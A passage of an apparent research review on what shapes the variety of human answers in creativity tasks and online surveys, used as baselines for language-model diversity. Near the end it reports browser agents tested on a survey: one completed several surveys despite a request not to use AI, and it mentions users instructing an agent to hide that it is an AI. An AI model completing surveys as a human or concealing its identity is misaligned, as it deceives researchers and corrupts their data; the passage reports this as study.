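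For people giving their own answers, lists had the opposite effect and reduced spread for every wording tested both with and without a list. When people were asked for the least similar item, the index rose from 0.06 without a list to 0.46 with one. An odd one out is easy to agree on when everyone sees the same set. In earlier experiments, people who were trying to match chose Mannheim from a list that also contained Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, presumably because it is the only one that is not a capital. Without a list, each person compares whichever cities come to mind. A request for something unusual can therefore increase the variety of answers when the question is open and reduce it when people choose from a list.

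### The instruction to be creative

Psychologists have mostly studied a different instruction, which asks people to be original without mentioning anyone else's answers. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies of this instruction, published between 1957 and 2016. Each study compared standard instructions, which don't mention creativity or quality, with explicit ones, which ask for ideas that are creative, original, unusual, clever or similar. Together the studies provided 165 measured differences between the two. Most participants were college students, and most studies took place in the United States.

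Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that explicit instructions to be creative raised originality by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person told to be creative was more original than about 80% of people given standard instructions.

The number of ideas hardly changed, with an average difference of 0.02. With one extreme result removed, flexibility (the number of categories that a person's ideas fall into) fell by 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.95 to 1.26, so the data are compatible with a very large fall, no change or a large rise.

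The originality result has problems too. Across all kinds of score, individual differences ranged from −8.68 to 9.69 standard deviations, which is hard to believe for a change of instructions. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated 25 of the 38 studies as weak and only two as strong. They also found signs of publication bias for originality and flexibility. Less precise studies tended to report more extreme effects, as one would expect if researchers hadn't published small studies with unimpressive results. Said-Metwaly and colleagues point out that a few extreme values, mostly from a 1986 study by Runco, could have produced the same pattern. Removing the three most extreme originality results one by one left an average of between 0.70 and 0.74, so the benefit doesn't depend on those results, though publication bias could still have inflated it.

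The average also hides large differences between kinds of study:

| Studies | Effect of explicit instructions on originality |
|---|---|
| No time limit | 1.84 |
| Time limit | 0.49 |
| Participants below college level | 2.47 |
| College participants | 0.50 |

An adult who has three minutes to complete an online task is more like the participants in the timed studies than like schoolchildren working at their own pace, so the best guess for that adult is an effect of about half a standard deviation. However, neither of the two estimates near that value was statistically distinguishable from zero. The table also compares different studies, and those with time limits may have differed from those without in other ways.

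The standard explanation is that people filter their ideas. Common ideas are easy to retrieve, so they tend to come first. A person who only wants relevant answers writes these down and stops when the next one is hard to find. The psychologist Thomas Ward called this following the path of least resistance. Someone told to be creative checks each idea against that goal, rejects the obvious ones and keeps looking.

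*Ready, set, create* (Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty, 2014) tested this account by asking each participant to be creative in one task and to produce as many ideas as possible in another. Participants gave better but fewer ideas when told to be creative, as one would expect if they were discarding some. The researchers also measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It only weakly predicted how many ideas people produced when they aimed for quantity, but it more strongly predicted how creative their ideas were when they aimed for creativity. That fits the filtering account, because keeping a goal in mind and suppressing the obvious answer both take mental effort.

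The fall in the number of ideas differs from the average of 0.02 in the meta-analysis, perhaps partly because the comparisons were different. Nusbaum and colleagues compared "be creative" with an instruction specifically to produce many ideas. The effect on the number of ideas also varied widely across the studies in the meta-analysis, and an average near zero can include decreases in some and increases in others.

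Filtering would also explain why instructions made more difference in untimed studies. People who reject their first five ideas need time to find others, and under a time limit they may have to settle for what they have. But people might instead think of the same ideas under both instructions and leave out the common ones when they write their answers. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by asking people to write down everything that comes to mind and then mark their most creative ideas.

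Researchers who build human baselines need to decide whether they want people's best work or their normal work. Said-Metwaly and colleagues cite Harrington's 1975 argument that a creativity test should measure the best a person can do, which makes sense for a test of ability. But a researcher who wants to know whether chatbots are making everyday writing more uniform needs samples of what people normally write, without being told to be creative. Azad and Baten's slogan writers were somewhere in between, because they were explicitly asked for novelty but had little time.

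### Whether more original answers are more varied

The meta-analysis cannot establish that people who are told to be creative give answers that differ more from one another. Of the 30 studies in it that used only tests like the alternative uses task, 14 measured originality with judges' ratings of individual answers. As in the brick example, judges can give every member of a group a high score for the same idea.

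Another seven studies scored answers by their rarity, which reflects spread only if the researchers calculated it separately within each group. Said-Metwaly and colleagues do not distinguish studies that did this from any that pooled the groups first. They found no significant difference between scoring methods in the effect of instructions, but the comparison had limited statistical power because there were few studies of some kinds.

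Telling people to be original is also not the same as telling them to give different kinds of ideas. Some experiments, including one by Runco and Okuda in 1991, gave separate instructions for originality and flexibility. The meta-analysis uses only the originality instruction from such studies. Even the flexibility instruction may not increase variety across a group, because it concerns the range of one person's ideas, and everyone could cover the same wide range.

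The filtering explanation itself doesn't predict that spread will increase. Suppose a share p of people would normally give the most common answer, and c is the chance that two people agree. Now suppose that everyone rejects the most common answer, and the people who would have given it choose among the remaining answers in the same proportions as everyone else. In a large group, the new chance of agreement is

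c′ = (c − p²) / (1 − p)²

The top of the fraction removes the pairs who agreed on the rejected answer, and the bottom rescales the remaining shares so that they add up to 1. A little algebra shows that c′ is lower than c only if

c < p / (2 − p)

So rejecting the top answer increases spread if that answer accounts for most of the agreement in the group, but reduces spread if there is a strong runner-up, because people who drop the first answer tend to switch to the second.

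Both cases occur among the people who answered freely in the 1994 experiment. For flowers, p is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.21, so the index of 0.16–0.18 lies below it. Among the 57 people who named something other than a rose, the index was 0.08–0.14. If everyone had avoided roses and chosen as those people did, the flowers would have been more varied. For colors, p is 0.39 and the threshold is 0.24, so the index of 0.27–0.28 lies above it. Among the 54 people who did not write blue, the index was 0.32–0.36, because more than half of them wrote red. Telling everyone to avoid the most obvious color could therefore have made their answers more alike, even though each person would have given an answer that was less common than blue when people answered freely.

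Real people are unlikely to all filter in the same way. One person may reject a single color and another five, which would tend to spread their answers out. They may also think of different alternatives once they have ruled out the easy answers. But they may share an idea of what a creative answer looks like, which could make their answers more alike. The calculation shows only that filtering can increase or decrease spread, depending on the question.

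In the closest thing to a direct test, people named the least similar member of a category. In free naming, this request produced an index of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for favorites and 0.21 for examples, so asking for something atypical made answers much more varied. But "least similar" is a strange request, and people may have understood it in different ways, which would itself add variety. The answers were also single words from familiar categories, and people were not asked to be creative. The result gives some support to the idea that unusual answers are more varied, but applying the figures to slogans or stories would be risky.

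Cued word generation would provide a better test. Participants see a noun and respond with a single verb, either freely or after a cue to be creative. One-word answers make it easy to count how often people agree. Researchers usually score the answers for originality by semantic distance, which is how far the verb's meaning is from the noun's. If most people answered "broom" with "sweep" in the free condition and "fly" in the creative one, the average distance would rise sharply while the coordination index stayed the same.

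Few published experiments seem to report how much answers overlap between people under both standard and creative instructions. Researchers who have kept the original answers could calculate the coordination index or crowding for each group without recruiting anyone new. They should draw one answer at random from each person, because people told to be creative may write shorter lists, and a person's first idea is usually more common than their later ones.

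## Time limits and the order in which ideas arrive

When people are asked for unusual uses for a brick, they often start with a wall, a fireplace or a garden path. People normally build with bricks, so these ideas come easily to almost everyone. After a few answers they run out of such uses and have to think about the brick differently, perhaps by considering its weight or imagining it broken into pieces. People do this in different ways, so their later ideas should overlap less than their first ones. A time limit could therefore reduce the variety of a group's answers by stopping people before they reach those later ideas.

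### The serial order effect

Later ideas tend to be more original, a pattern psychologists call the serial order effect. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson first demonstrated it in 1957. They gave adults 12 to 16 minutes for each of several tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and asked them to draw a line under their latest answer every two minutes. Answers became more creative as time passed. However, *Why do ideas get more creative across time?* (Beaty and Silvia, 2012) points out that the published curves left out anyone who gave fewer than 6, 8 or 10 answers, depending on the task, so they describe only the more productive participants.

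Beaty and Silvia gave 133 students ten minutes to think of creative uses for a brick. A computer recorded when each answer arrived, and three raters scored it for creativity without knowing who wrote it or when. Scores rose steeply with time and flattened slightly towards the end. Each student gave 13.6 answers on average, with a burst in the first two minutes and a rapid decline after that.

The traditional explanation comes from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who in 1962 described memory as a network of associations. Thinking of a brick activates closely related ideas first, and the activation then spreads to more remote ones. On this account, people mainly need time to reach original ideas. Beaty and Silvia argue that people also need effort and a good strategy. They cite a 2007 study by Gilhooly and colleagues, who asked people to think aloud while listing uses for an object. About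 97% began by recalling uses they already knew. Most later switched to a more productive method, such as taking the object apart and using the pieces.

If strategy matters, people who are good at controlling their attention should depend less on time. Beaty and Silvia tested this by measuring the students' fluid intelligence. Time made less difference to students with higher scores, and for those with the highest scores, the first ideas were about as creative as the last. These students were no slower to give their first answer, which suggests that they weren't thinking of obvious uses first and silently discarding them. The evidence is indirect because Beaty and Silvia didn't observe which strategies the students used. If they are right, extra time mainly helps people who use it to change their approach.

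### Averages and individuals

An average trend may not hold for a particular person. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, examined 4,752 answers from 202 people in Germany, who had two and a half minutes to list uses for each of three objects. Later answers were rated more creative, were less common in the sample and were more distant in meaning from the object. But an answer's position in the list explained only 2.4% of the variation in ratings, 3.5% in how common answers were and 0.1% in distance.

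An answer's position in the list is therefore a poor guide to whether it is original, but the average change can still be large enough to matter for a group. With each step down the list, answers became less common by about 10% of the average frequency, so five steps reduce frequency by about half of that average. Barbot and colleagues suspect that this measure exaggerates the effect, because a few very popular early answers strongly influence it. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure creativity, but it matters less for spread, which is low when many people give the same popular answers.

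The researchers also checked whether the same people showed the effect for each object, and mostly they didn't. Someone whose answers improved sharply for a paperclip was not noticeably more likely to improve as much for a rope. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the size of a person's improvement scored at most 0.31 across objects, compared with 0.84 for the number of ideas they gave. The effect could still exist in individuals. People gave only about eight answers per object, too few to estimate a personal trend precisely, and they may use different strategies for different objects.

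Findings conflict on which people show the effect. *Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking* reports that later ideas were more original among people who were good at mental shifting, the ability to switch between lines of thought, but not among people who were worse at it. Beaty and Silvia found the smallest effect among the most intelligent students, although one might expect them to be good at shifting too.

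Average originality at each position in a list can also be misleading, because only some people give long lists. In *It is not always better to have more ideas* (2022), 595 people completed four tasks, and their later ideas were again more original. But people who gave fewer ideas tended to be more original at every position. Twelfth ideas come only from people who gave many ideas, who tended to be less original, so comparing all first ideas with all twelfth ideas would understate how much more original each person's ideas become.

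*When does a paper clip become a sundial?* (2013) gave 293 people, including engineers, designers and students, three minutes to list uses for a paperclip. Those who listed more uses also listed a larger number of original ones. This only seems to conflict with the previous finding, because a long list can contain more original ideas even if its average idea is less original. On average, participants listed nine uses before reaching a highly original one, and those who never reached nine had few or no highly original uses.

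### What longer limits change

These studies follow people through a single session. Experiments that give some people more time than others test the effect of a limit more directly. Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined 57 measured differences from 12 studies of time limits. People with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher overall than those with less, and 0.89 higher on originality.

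The number of ideas and the number of categories they covered did not change significantly. But the estimates for both were large (1.02 and 0.74) and very imprecise, so the studies can't show that extra time has no effect on either.

The evidence is weak overall. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the 12 studies as weak, five as moderate and none as strong. The effect was 0.55 in American studies and 2.40 in the two studies from other countries, Canada and Germany, but two studies are too few to tell whether nationality matters. For an American online sample, 0.55 is probably the better guide. The overall estimate also showed signs of publication bias, although the originality estimate did not.

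Another problem is that researchers often score originality by counting a person's uncommon answers, so the score can rise just because the list gets longer. Someone who gives 6 answers, a third of them uncommon, scores 2. With twice as much time, they might give 12 answers, still a third of them uncommon, and score 4. An answer drawn at random from either list would have the same one-in-three chance of being uncommon.

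Said-Metwaly and colleagues could not test whether gains level off, because they used only the shortest and longest limits from each study. Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is more time better for divergent thinking?*, using 237 measured differences from 22 studies. More time improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. The researchers related this benefit to the extra time allowed and to its square. The squared term was negative, so performance improves with more time, but by less and less, in a curve they describe as an inverted J. This curve is for performance on these tests in general, and the curve for originality alone may have a different shape.

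### A deadline, the time people choose and the number of ideas

A deadline limits how long people can work, but they can stop sooner. Even with no time limit, an online participant who is paid by the task may finish in ten seconds.

Both reviews contain evidence that this distinction matters. Some studies compared a short limit with a longer one, while others compared a limit with no limit at all. One might expect people with no limit to gain the most, but they gained less:

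| Measure | Gain from a longer limit | Gain from having no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas (Said-Metwaly and colleagues) | 2.25 | 0.10 |
| Number of categories (Said-Metwaly and colleagues) | 1.53 | 0.33 |
| Overall performance (Paek and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Removing the limit had almost no effect on the number of ideas. This may be because people who have ten minutes treat that as the expected length of the task, while people with no limit leave when they first get stuck. Said-Metwaly and colleagues mention an older suggestion that time pressure keeps people focused. The comparison relies on few studies, and the longer limits may have come from studies that differed in other ways. Researchers can directly record how long participants spent thinking, which "no time limit" describes poorly.

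The number of ideas requested is a separate condition from the time limit. A person who must give ten ideas has to keep searching past the point where they would have stopped, with or without a time limit. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), in *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada*, asked students to write the first four members that came to mind for categories such as birds and sports. Earlier American studies had instead given people 30 seconds to list as many as they could. Kantner and Lindsay cite evidence from 1982 that the choice between these methods makes little or no difference to which members appear typical. For familiar categories, a short deadline and a small quota may therefore give similar results. But both methods collect several answers from each person, so the comparison can't show what happens when people give only one.

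Participants may also use the page layout to infer how many ideas a researcher wants. Hofelich Mohr, Sell and Lindsay, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, found that the visual design of the answer box in an online survey affected how many uses people listed and how detailed and original those uses were. People might read a single short box as a request for one idea, even if the instructions invite more.

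### First answers and later answers

A study that takes one quick answer from each person mostly collects first ideas. If the account at the start of this section is right, these are the ideas people are most likely to have in common.

The evidence on word associations fits this pattern. *Child-oriented word associations improve models of early word learning* reports that when people gave three associations with a word, without imagining a child as the listener, the words became longer and less common from the first to the third. *The language of marketing hyperbole and consumer perception*, a study of Glasgow's image, compares variety directly and found 1.78 times as many unique terms among people's last associations as among their first. Each person supplies one first word and one last word, so a difference in sample size is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the count doesn't show how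 often two people gave the same word, and single-word associations are much simpler than slogans or stories.

A hypothetical example shows how the order of ideas could affect the coordination index. Suppose 30% of people think of a doorstop first, 20% a paperweight and 10% a weapon, and the remaining 40% are split equally among forty rarer uses. Each person then keeps choosing from the uses they haven't yet given, with the same relative preferences as before. In a comparison group, people can think of only three uses, which 50%, 30% and 20% of them give first.

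| Position in the list | Index with 43 possible uses | Index with 3 possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | – |
| Fifth | 0.04 | – |

When there are many possible uses, two people's fifth answers are much less likely to match than their first, because by then most people have given the popular uses and moved on to different rare ones. When there are only three, the chance of a match falls slightly and then rises, because many people are left with the same unpopular answer. Later ideas add variety only if there are enough uncommon ideas to find. The example assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has the same preferences and never changes strategy.

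Suppose a language model's answers to the same question have an index of 0.40. The human-relative diversity ratio calculated from this index is 0.70 if the baseline is people's first answers, and 0.62 if it is their fifth. The ratio changes only modestly because people's answers seldom match in either case. Comparing the indexes directly makes the difference look larger, because the model's answers match about three times as often as people's first answers and about ten times as often as their fifth.

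Some baselines include later answers as well as first ones. Azad and Baten, for example, drew one slogan at random from each person's list. In the example with 43 uses, drawing one of each person's first five answers at random gives an index of 0.07, half the figure for first answers. The problem affects one-answer requests, such as "name a tree", more.

Even then, the answer a person types may not be the first one they thought of. Someone told to be creative may reject several ideas before writing anything. Asking people to think of several ideas and submit the best one might help, but they may still choose their first. *Generating More Ideas Makes Me Feel Better, Yet I Still Like My First Idea* (Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo, 2025) suggests this in its title.

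Researchers could use existing data to compare how often people's first answers match with how often their later answers do. For each word in 57 categories, Kantner and Lindsay published the percentage of students who wrote it first and the percentage who wrote it anywhere among their four answers. Subtracting the first percentage from the second gives the percentage who wrote it second, third or fourth, from which researchers could estimate how often two students' later answers would match. The students were told to give common, typical members of each category, so any drop in matches from first to later answers might be larger among people who were free to answer as they liked.

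## Pay, effort and answers written by a machine

Extra time helps only people who use it, and people paid a flat fee for turning up and finishing have little reason to look for a second idea. Researchers can raise the fee, or they can offer a bonus based on the number of ideas, how a judge rates them or how rare they are. The same amount of bonus money may have a different effect depending on which of these it rewards.

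Economists have compared these arrangements in laboratory experiments. They usually measure how many ideas people produce and how good or original each idea is, and seldom report how often two people gave the same one. The experiments therefore show fairly well whether pay makes people work harder, but only indirectly whether it makes their answers differ more from one another.

### A higher fee or a prize

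*Incentivizing Creativity* (Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke, 2016) compared extra pay with a prize in an experiment with more than 1,000 people in German university laboratories. Each group had one employer and four workers. Some workers listed unusual uses for a sheet of paper, a tin can and a cord, with three minutes for each object. Others did a routine task, dragging sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. All workers earned 3 euros for the first round. For the second, workers in the control groups earned 6 euros. The other workers earned 3 euros again, but some employers could give each worker 3 euros more as a gift, and others could offer a prize of 6 euros to each of their two best workers. If the employer agreed to the gift or the prize, average pay in the second round was therefore the same in all three arrangements.

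The prize substantially raised scores on both tasks, but the gift raised them only on the slider task. Bradler and colleagues' explanation is that workers who want to repay an employer's kindness can see what one more slider is worth but can't tell how much an idea will earn.

The control groups provide a rough test of whether higher pay improves answers. Their fee doubled between the first and second rounds, but their average score on the uses task hardly changed. The object also changed, from paper to a tin can, and tiredness or a harder object could have hidden a benefit from the higher fee. Still, nothing in the results from the control groups or the workers who received gifts suggests that a higher flat fee alone would make people more inventive.

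The scores are a poor measure of how much people's answers differed from one another. Workers gained a point for each valid use, a point for each category their uses covered, and one or two extra points for rare uses. They could raise their score just by writing more. The rarity points depended on answers pooled from over 700 people across the different pay schemes, so those points don't show how much answers varied within any one group. The higher scores could have come from answers that overlapped more, less or just as much.

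### What the bonus rewards

Sarrazin (2026), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, kept average pay the same and changed only what the bonus rewarded. In groups of three, 480 people wrote clues for six target words, such as "farm", and another 160 people tried to guess the words. Each clue was a pair of words, and obvious words such as "tractor" were not allowed. People first wrote clues alone, then discussed and revised them, and then chose one pair as a group.

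Members of the control groups earned 13 euros each. Members of the other groups earned 8 to 20 euros, with an average of 13, depending on how their group ranked among five. One bonus rewarded the number of clues, another the quality of the chosen clue (how quickly a guesser found the word), and the third originality (how far the clue was in meaning from the target word). The table shows how each bonus changed the results. The control groups averaged 5.4 clue pairs per word, an originality score of 61 and a quality score of 0.9 out of 3.

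| Bonus for | Clue pairs per word | Average originality | Quality of the chosen clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.20 |
| Quality | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.36 |
| Originality | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.26 |

Paying for the number of clues increased their originality by 0.29 standard deviations, while paying for originality did not increase it. The bonus for number also had a large effect on the number of clues, of up to 0.68 standard deviations. The other two bonuses significantly improved quality, but none of the changes of 0.2 in the table was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

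The serial order effect helps to explain this. In Sarrazin's data, each additional clue pair a person wrote for a word was about 1.5 points more original than the one before. A bonus for the number of clues gives people a reason to write more, and the larger number of clues accounted for roughly 40% of the gain in originality.

People offered a bonus for originality have no obvious way to earn it. Sarrazin found no sign that the bonus made people work harder, and suggests that they may not have known what would count as original. Everyone, including the control groups, read in advance that the researchers would measure originality, so the experiment tests what money adds when people already know the aim. Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that instructions to be creative can raise originality considerably. Once people know that originality is the aim, a bonus may add little.

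Paying for number seemed to widen the range of each person's ideas too, although much of that gain is probably arithmetic. The average distance between two of a person's ideas rose by only about 1 point from a base of 71, and the difference was not significant after people revised their clues. The average distance between each word and the center of all that person's words rose by about 4 points from a base of 29. But this second distance grows with the number of words. If any two of a person's n words have a cosine similarity of r, each word's distance from the center is

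1 − √{[1 + (n − 1)r] / n}

With r at 0.28, close to its value in the experiment, the distance is 0.32 for four words and 0.37 for six (32 and 37 points on Sarrazin's scale), even though the difference between any two words is the same in both cases. The bonus added about two thirds of a clue pair per person, enough to raise the distance by 3 or 4 points with no change in how varied the ideas were. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Sarrazin adjusted for the number of ideas.

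These measures describe the spread within each person's answers. Measuring the spread between people would require comparing the clues that different people wrote for the same word before discussing them. Sarrazin recorded those clues but did not report this comparison.

Group discussion also removed some of the originality people had shown alone. The average score fell from 61.8 for the first drafts to 60.8 after revision and 59.4 for the chosen clues, and none of the bonuses prevented this. Dropping a remote clue is sensible when a stranger has to guess the word, so the loss may be smaller for slogans or stories. Still, the result suggests that a baseline of people's single best answers may be more conventional than the ideas they considered.

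### When bonuses fail

Other experiments also suggest that paying for originality is no better than paying for ideas of any kind, though the results are not fully consistent. *Quantity, Quality and Originality* (Laske and Schröder, 2017) compared a fixed wage with payments per idea, some of which also depended on quality or originality. The payments affected the number of ideas and their average quality, but not their average originality. Paying for quantity and originality together produced the most ideas that were both good and original. *Piece-Rate Incentives and Idea Generation* (Laske, Römer and Schröder, 2024) found that paying for any idea produced at least as many good and original ideas as paying only for success. Sarrazin describes a small 2008 experiment by Kachelmeier and others, in which adding a reward for creativity to a reward for quantity reduced output without making it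 more creative.

Bonuses can even do harm when people must submit a single piece of work. In *Incentives for creativity*, Erat and Gneezy (2015) asked 257 people to design a rebus, a puzzle that hides a phrase in words or pictures. Everyone received 5 dollars for taking part and knew that judges would rate their puzzle from 1 to 10 for creativity. Some participants could earn no bonus, some received 2 dollars per point, and others competed in pairs, where the winner received 4 dollars per point and the loser received no bonus. Half had ten minutes and half had up to an hour.

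Payment per point had no clear effect on creativity. Competition lowered the average rating by 0.69 points, roughly half a standard deviation, though the drop was significant only for women. Both bonuses made people work longer, from an average of 14 minutes without a bonus to 17 with competition and 19 with payment per point. Erat and Gneezy think that competition made people perform worse under pressure.

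The ratings also varied less when there was a bonus. With no time limit, the variance was 2.93 without a bonus, 1.50 with payment per point and 1.14 with competition, and the pattern was similar with the ten-minute limit. The average rating didn't rise, as it should have if the bonuses had only eliminated careless puzzles, so there were probably fewer outstanding puzzles too. This resembles a narrowing of the answers, but ratings don't show whether the puzzles themselves became more alike.

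Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between experiments. In Bradler and colleagues' experiment, every extra idea raised the score, while the rebus designers could draw as many puzzles as they liked but had to submit just one. Sarrazin's review mentions a 2020 experiment in which bonuses lowered creativity on problems with a single solution but could raise it when the same problems allowed several. It also cites Charness and Grieco (2019), who found that bonuses helped on tasks with constraints but were less effective when people could create almost anything. On that evidence, a bonus is more likely to help someone listing uses for a tin can than someone writing a story on any subject.

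Pay can also affect variety by changing who takes part. ZEW, a German economic research institute, describes a software company that started rewarding employees for novel ideas. More employees took part, and the ideas improved. Sarrazin cites a field experiment at a technology company in which rewards also attracted more participants, but each gave fewer ideas, so the total did not change. *The Creativity Contest* (2021) examines how the number of prizes and the identity of the judge affect participation and the quality of ideas. A wider mix of people might well produce a wider mix of ideas, but measures of participation and quality can't show whether that happened.

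### Whether rewards spoil the task

Many psychologists have argued that rewards make people less creative by reducing their interest in the task. Someone who enjoys drawing and starts being paid for it may come to see money as the reason to draw, and care less about the result. Erat and Gneezy cite early experiments supporting this view, including one from 1982 that offered children at a party prizes for the best collages. They point out that such studies typically used fairly small rewards, and that larger ones might more than make up for any lost interest.

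Bradler and colleagues added a third round, with no gift or prize, to see whether the prize had done lasting damage to people's interest. If it had, their scores should have fallen below those of the control groups. Instead, the losers returned to their original level, and the winners did better than comparable people in the control groups. Winning might have made people more confident or more grateful to their employer, which could have hidden some loss of interest. The losers are better evidence because they had no such boost and still did no worse than before the prize.

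In Erat and Gneezy's study, bonuses made people spend longer on their puzzles, which is also evidence against crowding out. But time is an imperfect measure of interest, because a person who has stopped enjoying a task may work on it longer to win money.

Reviews of many studies support a more moderate position. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples with over 200,000 people in total. Rewards better predicted how much people did, while interest in the task better predicted how well they did it, and the two did not necessarily work against each other. A 2012 meta-analysis by Byron and Khazanchi found that rewards can increase creativity when people have to be creative to earn them. But much of the published evidence may overstate the benefits of rewards. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala,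 Havranek and colleagues) collected 1,568 estimates from economics, covering many kinds of work. After correction for publication bias, the effects in field experiments were zero or tiny.

Crowding out is probably a minor concern for online baselines. Most participants are there for the money, so they have less interest in the task to lose than a child making a collage. A more serious concern is that they may have no reason to do the task well.

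### How low effort can narrow or widen a set of answers

People who make little effort may stop at the first acceptable idea, so their answers can overlap. They may also type something irrelevant, which adds apparent variety. These two effects can cancel out.

In the earlier hypothetical example, people can think of 43 uses for a brick. The coordination index is 0.14 if everyone submits their first idea, and 0.07 if everyone thinks of five and submits one at random. If 30% of the people in the first group instead type unrelated text, with no two alike, only 49% of pairs consist of two real answers (0.7 × 0.7), so the group's index falls to 0.49 × 0.14, or 0.07. The group then appears as varied as the one whose members think of five ideas. If a researcher removes the invalid answers, the index returns to 0.14 and the difference becomes visible.

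Careless text doesn't always add variety. If half of the careless people type "yes" and half type "no", two careless answers match half the time. That adds 0.09 × 0.5 to the index, raising it to 0.11.

In a bad sample, 30% of participants could realistically give poor answers to open questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy, recruiting them through Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In a version on Mechanical Turk that blocked copying and pasting, 29% of participants gave poor answers. Some wrote just "yes" or "no", and one answered "traffic jam" to a question about rules for combining data.

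Participants on Mechanical Turk and Prolific all earned $1.25 for a five-minute survey and had approval rates above 98% for earlier work, but the two platforms differed greatly. In the ordinary survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, which may mean that some of them were working together. No Prolific participants had closely related addresses. Xu and Malkin also cite research from well before chatbots were common that found worse data on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Neither pay nor approval rates can explain this gap, so researchers should report the platform as well as the pay.

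Laboratories seem to discourage some of this behavior. Before their main survey, Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers and did not see certain habits that were common online, such as browsing other websites during the survey. Bradler and colleagues gave their laboratory workers a button that locked the screen for 20 seconds and paid them 5 cents, but few used it much. The temptation was small, since pressing it throughout a three-minute round would have earned only about 45 cents, but the result suggests that these workers were not just waiting for the session to end.

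None of these comparisons shows how effort changes the spread of valid answers. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people on one platform to different bonuses, remove invalid answers and compare how often the remaining ones match. A bonus for submitting more ideas would be a good one to test, because Sarrazin's results show that it makes people search longer.

### Participants who use a chatbot

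Some participants now answer open questions by pasting them into a language model. These answers are usually fluent and relevant, so they remain after researchers remove invalid text. Xu and Malkin designed their survey mainly to study this problem and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted as well as their answers.

Xu and Malkin suspected a participant of using a language model if the participant had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted text at least once for every open question, or had admitted at the end of the survey to using AI. These rules could wrongly flag someone who writes in a separate document, and they miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to check who had used a model.

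The rules flagged 8% of participants in the standard survey on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, so admissions alone would have been a poor measure of AI use.

One question was about how drone operators should handle people's data. Suspected machine answers were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the other answers. But they also covered more themes, with a median of four per answer compared with one. For example, a chatbot's answer might mention consent, security, storage and deletion, while a person might ask only for deletion. If many participants submit the same broad list, each answer covers many themes but the answers vary little.

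These figures probably reflect more than the use of a chatbot. The suspected answers had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the rest, and longer answers to the same question may share more content. The percentages also imply that 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153. If some of the Mechanical Turk accounts belonged to people working together, that could also have made their answers more alike.

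The two groups also differed on simple questions. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using a machine chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. The other participants more often named a relative, a friend or a performer, and only one chose a scientist. Machine answers can therefore be repetitive and still add variety to a human sample, because they may repeat answers that people rarely give.

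### What reduces machine answers, and how common they are

Xu and Malkin tried three changes to the survey. On Prolific, the share of participants suspected of using AI fell from 8% to zero when they were asked not to use it. It fell to 2% when the survey was twice as long and paid twice as much, although the researchers had expected an increase. With about 50 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. On Mechanical Turk, the estimated share fell from 84% to at least 27% when copy and paste were blocked, but the two figures come from different methods. With copy and paste blocked, 29% of participants gave poor answers, so some people apparently replaced a chatbot's answer with a careless one.

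Common methods of screening for machine-written answers don't work very well. Suspected participants took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't significant. Researchers who remove only the fastest participants would therefore miss many of the suspected ones. Counting how often people left the survey page also produced many errors, both missing suspected participants and flagging others.

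AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a survey without the participant copying anything. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin made 270 attempts with agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. Google's agent refused every time. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of its 30. Claude's typing left no trace of copying or pasting, so the copy-and-paste rules would have missed it. However, it nearly always identified itself as an AI when asked in a survey question. Users could try to prevent this disclosure by giving more detailed instructions, and newer agents may behave differently.

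Estimates of how many people use language models in online studies vary widely:

| Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk | Copying, pasting and admissions in Xu and Malkin's survey |
| 34% of participants in an online survey | Participants' own reports |
| 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers | A classifier and typing records, in a task that asked for summaries |
| About 30% of open-ended survey answers | Similarity to text from language models |
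| Up to 45% of participants | Any copying or pasting, so an upper limit |

Xu and Malkin cite the last four figures from earlier studies. The studies differ in their tasks, dates and definitions, so an average of the figures would mean little. Summaries are particularly easy to delegate to a machine, and people may copy and paste for innocent reasons.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers about their experience. Of 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, though this doesn't show how many answers were affected. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting the signs. About a third of the 44 had noticed strong similarity between different workers' answers. After finding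 suspected answers, 57% excluded some of them, but 14% kept some without special treatment.

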